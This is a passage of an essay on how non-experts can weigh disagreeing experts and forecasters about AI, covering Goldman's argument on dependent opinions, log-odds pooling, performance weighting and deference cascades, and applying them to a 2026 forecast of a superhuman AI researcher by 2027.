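Her method suits questions on which almost all the qualified people agree. Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, repeats an objection that credentials don't help when equally eminent scientists from different fields disagree, as they did about whether children should go to school during the covid pandemic. Disputes about AI are usually like that, with computer scientists, economists, security specialists and professional forecasters all claiming to be the right people to ask. They may not agree until after the predicted event,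 and someone choosing a career or voting on a law has to act on some estimate in the meantime.

Responsibility is the part of a forecaster's reputation that carries over best to claims about AI, because people can observe it before any outcome is known. A listener can check whether a forecaster gives dates and probabilities, publishes the reasoning behind them, grades old forecasts and answers critics. But these habits are evidence of care more than of accuracy. For example, the AI Futures Project published its code, and the code had serious faults.

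*Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* (2022) criticizes much of the work on appeals to expert opinion for ignoring research on how well experts perform. The same criticism applies to Goldman's and Anderson's lists, since neither of them measured which items predict accuracy. The forecasting research that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed did measure some of these items, and past accuracy ranked at the top as a predictor, with résumés at the bottom.

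### Ten experts who copied one another

When several well-known people say the same thing about AI, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than one person's opinion. Goldman argues against counting heads with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A listener who knows what the guru thinks learns nothing from hearing the followers repeat it, even though they are exactly as accurate as the guru.

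Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both assert a claim. The combined likelihood ratio is:

ratio for both = ratio for X × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true / chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

Suppose X's assertion has a ratio of 4. If Y is a blind follower, Y agrees with X 100% of the time whether or not the claim is true, so the second part of the formula is 1 and the combined ratio is still 4. The combined ratio is also 4 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector." Ten experts who each reached the same view independently, with a ratio of 4 each, would have a combined ratio of over a million, compared with 4 for one expert and nine reflectors.

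Y's agreement adds evidence if Y is less likely to agree with X when X is wrong than when X is right. This happens, for instance, if Y ran a separate experiment or looked for flaws in X's reasons. Suppose Y checks X's reasoning and then agrees 80% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Y's agreement then raises the combined ratio from 4 to 5.3. If nine colleagues check the reasoning in the same way, so that they all catch a mistake or all miss it, the ratio is still 5.3 when all nine agree.

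Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that dependent opinions are not worthless in general. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing, and he offers a qualified defense of giving weight to the number of experts on each side.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also argues that dependent opinions can be evidence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her argument with a logic exam. A student who wants to cheat sees that Anna has one answer and that Beth and Chad have another, but also saw Chad copy from Beth. Chad's copying is still some evidence for Beth's answer if he checked her working first, or at least considered whether she was good at logic. Lackey says that if he would have copied anybody, he is simply a bad reasoner.

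Goldman's formula already allows for this, since a student who chooses carefully whom to follow isn't a non-discriminating reflector. So the practical disagreement is about how carefully people choose whom to follow.

Another opinion can add no evidence, even from a careful, competent person. In Barnett's example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads and is right 90% of the time. Millions of other people judge by how the chickens strut and are also right 90% of the time. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the chance that it is male is about 50%, because only two methods have been used and they are equally accurate. Barnett concludes that another opinion counts only to the extent that the listener couldn't have predicted it from the opinions already heard.

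By this test, a habitual warner's endorsement or a habitual skeptic's dismissal tells a non-expert almost nothing about whether a new warning about AI is right.

### Moving part of the way

Goldman reached a mixed conclusion, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* rejects this whole approach to choosing between experts. But a listener who thinks in probabilities doesn't have to choose, and can move their own estimate part of the way towards each forecaster's.

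The easiest way to do this uses log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The formula is:

new log-odds = own log-odds + w × (forecaster's log-odds − own log-odds)

The weight w is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the listener ignores the forecaster, and at 1 the listener adopts the forecast.

Suppose the listener thinks a claim about AI is 20% likely and a forecaster says 70%. In log-odds, these are −1.39 and 0.85. If the forecaster has a good record on similar questions, the listener might average the two, giving the forecaster's log-odds a weight w of 0.5. The result is −0.27, or 43%. If the forecaster's record is on unrelated questions, such as elections, a w of 0.1 gives −1.16, or 24%.

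Suppose a second forecaster says 65% but relied mostly on the one who said 70%. The listener, now at 43%, should again use a small weight, because the 43% already reflects most of this opinion. A w of 0.1 moves the listener only to 45%. If the second forecaster had worked independently and had an equally good record, a w of 0.5 would have moved the listener to 54%.

This differs from multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio. The forecaster who says 70% has probably seen the same public test scores as the listener, so treating the 70% as entirely new evidence would count those scores twice.

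The weights are judgments, but a simple model shows what they should depend on. Suppose the listener and the forecaster both make errors that don't lean in either direction, and their errors are independent. The most accurate weight is then:

w = (listener's typical error)² / ((listener's typical error)² + (forecaster's typical error)²)

If the forecaster's and the listener's typical errors are the same size, w is 0.5. If the forecaster's are half as large as the listener's, w is 0.8, and if they are three times as large, w is 0.1. A weight of 0.5 on the forecaster's view is high for a listener who has studied the question closely and low for one who started with a guess.

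Nobody can measure these errors for most claims about AI, but listeners can ask what would make them larger or smaller. A long record on similar questions is a reason to raise w, as is access to evidence the listener can't see, such as unreleased models. The listener should lower w if the forecaster's argument has already persuaded them, because their own number then partly reflects the forecaster's view. If the forecaster's errors are known to lean in one direction, it is better to correct the forecast before applying the formula.

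For very small probabilities, averaging in log-odds instead of taking an ordinary average makes a big difference. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the probability of AI extinction at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%. The ordinary average is 1.7%, while the log-odds average is 1.1%. The ordinary average makes more sense if the listener thinks one group understands the world correctly but doesn't know which. Log-odds make more sense if both groups misread the same evidence slightly, in different ways. The superforecasters and experts disagreed about how the world works, so the ordinary average is probably better here.

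### Do better forecasters deserve more weight?

When forecasters' track records are short, giving more weight to those who have done better will partly reward luck, and a plain average of everyone's forecasts may do better.

The longest-running test of this comes from risk analysis. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for combining the judgments of engineers and scientists on questions with little data, such as how likely a dam is to fail. Each expert first answers calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. They give a best guess and a range for each quantity. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true values as often as they should. Those who do badly enough get no weight.

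Performance weighting will look good if the analyst sets the weights and tests them on the same questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke addressed this in 2017 with cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. Across 33 studies, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 when the researchers used the same questions for both steps, and in 26 under cross-validation. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win in at least 26 of 33 studies about one time in a thousand.

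Cooke invented the method, so he has an interest in the result, but cross-validation was a fair way to make the test harder. The people in the studies all answered the same questions, which had known answers and came from the field they were being asked about. Public debate about AI has no such group, so a listener comparing two podcast guests has no shared set of answers to judge them by.

A non-expert can average forecasts without knowing the forecasters' track records. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This works because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel.

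Averaging forecasts doesn't cancel errors that everyone shares. On the Olympiad question, superforecasters and experts both put the chance of a gold medal below 10%, so any weighted average of the two would also have been below 10%. A sensible listener might therefore start from the median of a large group and move some way towards the forecasts of people who have been more accurate about the pace of AI. How far to move depends on how many separate tests those people have passed, and most have passed two or three.

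### What to say and what to act on

The listener who went from 20% to 43% now has two useful numbers. The 20% is an impression, which is how the evidence looks to that listener without deferring to anyone. The 43% is an overall belief, which also takes account of what other people think. People misunderstand each other when someone reports one of these numbers and others take it for the other.

Suppose ten people discuss a claim in turn. The first has an impression of 70%, and the other nine all have impressions of 20%. If everyone states their own impression, the average (in log-odds) is 24%. If instead each person moves halfway from their own impression towards the average of what the others have said so far before speaking, the second person says 43%, the third 37% and the fourth 33%, and the average of the ten statements is 35%. The first speaker then has about 35% of the influence on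 the average instead of 10%, and someone who hears only the ten statements can't tell that this has happened.

This is a mild deference cascade. Cascades can be much worse when people say only "yes" or "no." Suppose each of a thousand people has an impression that is right two times in three, and they announce their answers one by one. If the first two people both say "yes," the third should say "yes" too, even with an impression of "no," because two impressions outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third's answer and is in the same position, as is everyone after that. If the true answer is "no," there is a one in nine chance that the first two people are both wrong, and then the other 998 will join them, even though each has reasoned correctly. If they had all stated their own impressions, the majority would almost certainly have been right. Coady uses economists'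 work on such cascades to identify what he thinks is true in Goldman's view.

People are often advised to argue from their own impressions but act on their overall beliefs, which also take other people's views into account. Someone whose impression is that AI has a 40% chance of causing human extinction should explain the reasons for 40%, because other people can learn from them. But if most well-informed people think the chance is much lower, that person might decide how to spend their money as if it were 10%.

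The advice has a drawback, because an impression is usually less accurate than an overall belief. A politician who hears "40%" will reasonably mistake the impression for the speaker's best estimate. Speakers can avoid this by giving both numbers and saying which is which. Arguing from impressions also doesn't make people independent, because if everyone in a group has read the same essays, their impressions will agree.

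### A claim from November 2026

A non-expert can try the whole procedure on the AI Futures Project's November forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

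The group says only "probably", so the listener has to choose a probability. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is harder than the AI researcher, so the group's chance for the AI researcher should be higher, and 65% is a fair reading of "probably".

Before the update, even the highest estimate in the group was only a 50% chance that this milestone would arrive before 2029. A listener who knew this might have started by giving it a 10% chance of arriving before 2028.

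The group's main evidence is a report by METR, a testing organization, which estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and the group concludes that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

A non-expert can check some of this. The arithmetic is right, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The same calculation then gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4, which includes both a modest effect and a large one.

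The group then used several simple methods to turn the speed-up into a date. Most gave dates between July and December 2027, and one gave mid-2028. The methods mostly assume that the recent acceleration will continue, and all would be wrong if it faded, so their results don't independently confirm one another. The group's more complex model gave an earlier date, February 2027, but only after the group discarded every simulated future that didn't match the speed-up. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. The forecasters say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why the model was wrong.

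The listener now has to judge how much weight to give the METR report. Suppose a report like this had a 60% chance of appearing by now if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, and a 15% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the listener's probability from 10% to 31%, and that 31% is the listener's impression.

The *AI 2027* forecasters have a relevant record on AI, and it is better than most. Their scenario has run ahead of events, but by a fairly steady amount. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says that Eli Lifland ranks first in a forecasting program run by RAND, a research institute. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is praising a colleague, but the ranking doesn't depend on his opinion. Because the group is famous for a scenario set in 2027, it has a motive to return to that year, but in 2025 it moved its dates later when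 the evidence pointed that way.

The AI Futures Project's recent history is a reason for caution. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident" in them. They made the large revision less than three months later. Earlier in the year, the group had also guessed that by the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be very confident whether AI would take over its own development in 2027.

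A relevant track record might justify a weight w of 0.5. But the listener has already counted the METR report, which is the group's main reason, so 0.3 seems better. Moving 30% of the way from 31% to 65% in log-odds gives 41%.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also describes Paul Christiano and others revising their views after the same METR report. If the listener takes Mowshowitz's figure as 45% and uses a w of 0.1, the estimate stays at 41%. Someone who multiplied their odds by 4 each time a forecaster cited the METR report would go from 10% to 88% after hearing three of them, even though the evidence was one report.

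The listener chose both the likelihood ratio for the METR report and the weight on the group, so the listener can check how much other choices would have changed the result.

| Likelihood ratio for the METR report | Impression | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 22% | 30% | 39% |
| 4 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 48% |
| 8 | 47% | 49% | 53% | 56% |

The results run from 22% to 56%. The weight given to the report affects them more than the listener's trust in the group does. Mowshowitz gives a reason to choose a low ratio. He argues that people should have revised their estimates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a similar pace. A listener who had revised then would have started above 10% and should react less to the report.

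The forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. If the listener thinks there is a 15% chance of a slowdown large enough to delay the milestone past 2027, the chance that it arrives by then is 0.85 × 41%, or about 35%.

In a discussion, this listener should give 31% as their own reading of the evidence and explain why. When making plans, they should use 35%. Mowshowitz warns against plans that need AI to take longer than this and plans that fail if it does, and both warnings apply at 35%.

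Lifland and colleagues also recommend that the industry pause the development of the most advanced AI, or at least slow it greatly. Bennett separates believing what an expert says from doing what the expert recommends. A patient can accept a doctor's account of a tumor without accepting the doctor's advice, because the doctor may not know what matters most to the patient. Likewise, a listener who moves towards the group's dates because of its record still has to decide separately about a pause. That decision also depends on what such an AI would do, what would be lost in a pause and who would lose it, and the group's record on dates is no evidence about any of these.
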